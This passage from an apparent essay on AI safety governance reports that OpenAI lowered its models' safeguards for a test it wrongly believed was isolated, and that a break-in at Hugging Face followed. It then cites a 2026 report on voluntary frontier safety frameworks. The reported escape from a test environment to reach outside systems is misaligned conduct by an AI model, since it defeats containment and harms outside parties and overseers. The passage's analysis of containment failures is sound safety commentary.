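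But the break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI, which had one of the largest computing fleets in the world. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a test and wrongly believed the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame these human decisions, and point out that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. A leading developer also runs the most capable systems first, so the same lapse could do more harm there than at a developer that is behind.

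Money can pay for precautions, but developers still largely decide whether to take them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025. Most risk management was still voluntary, it found, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.
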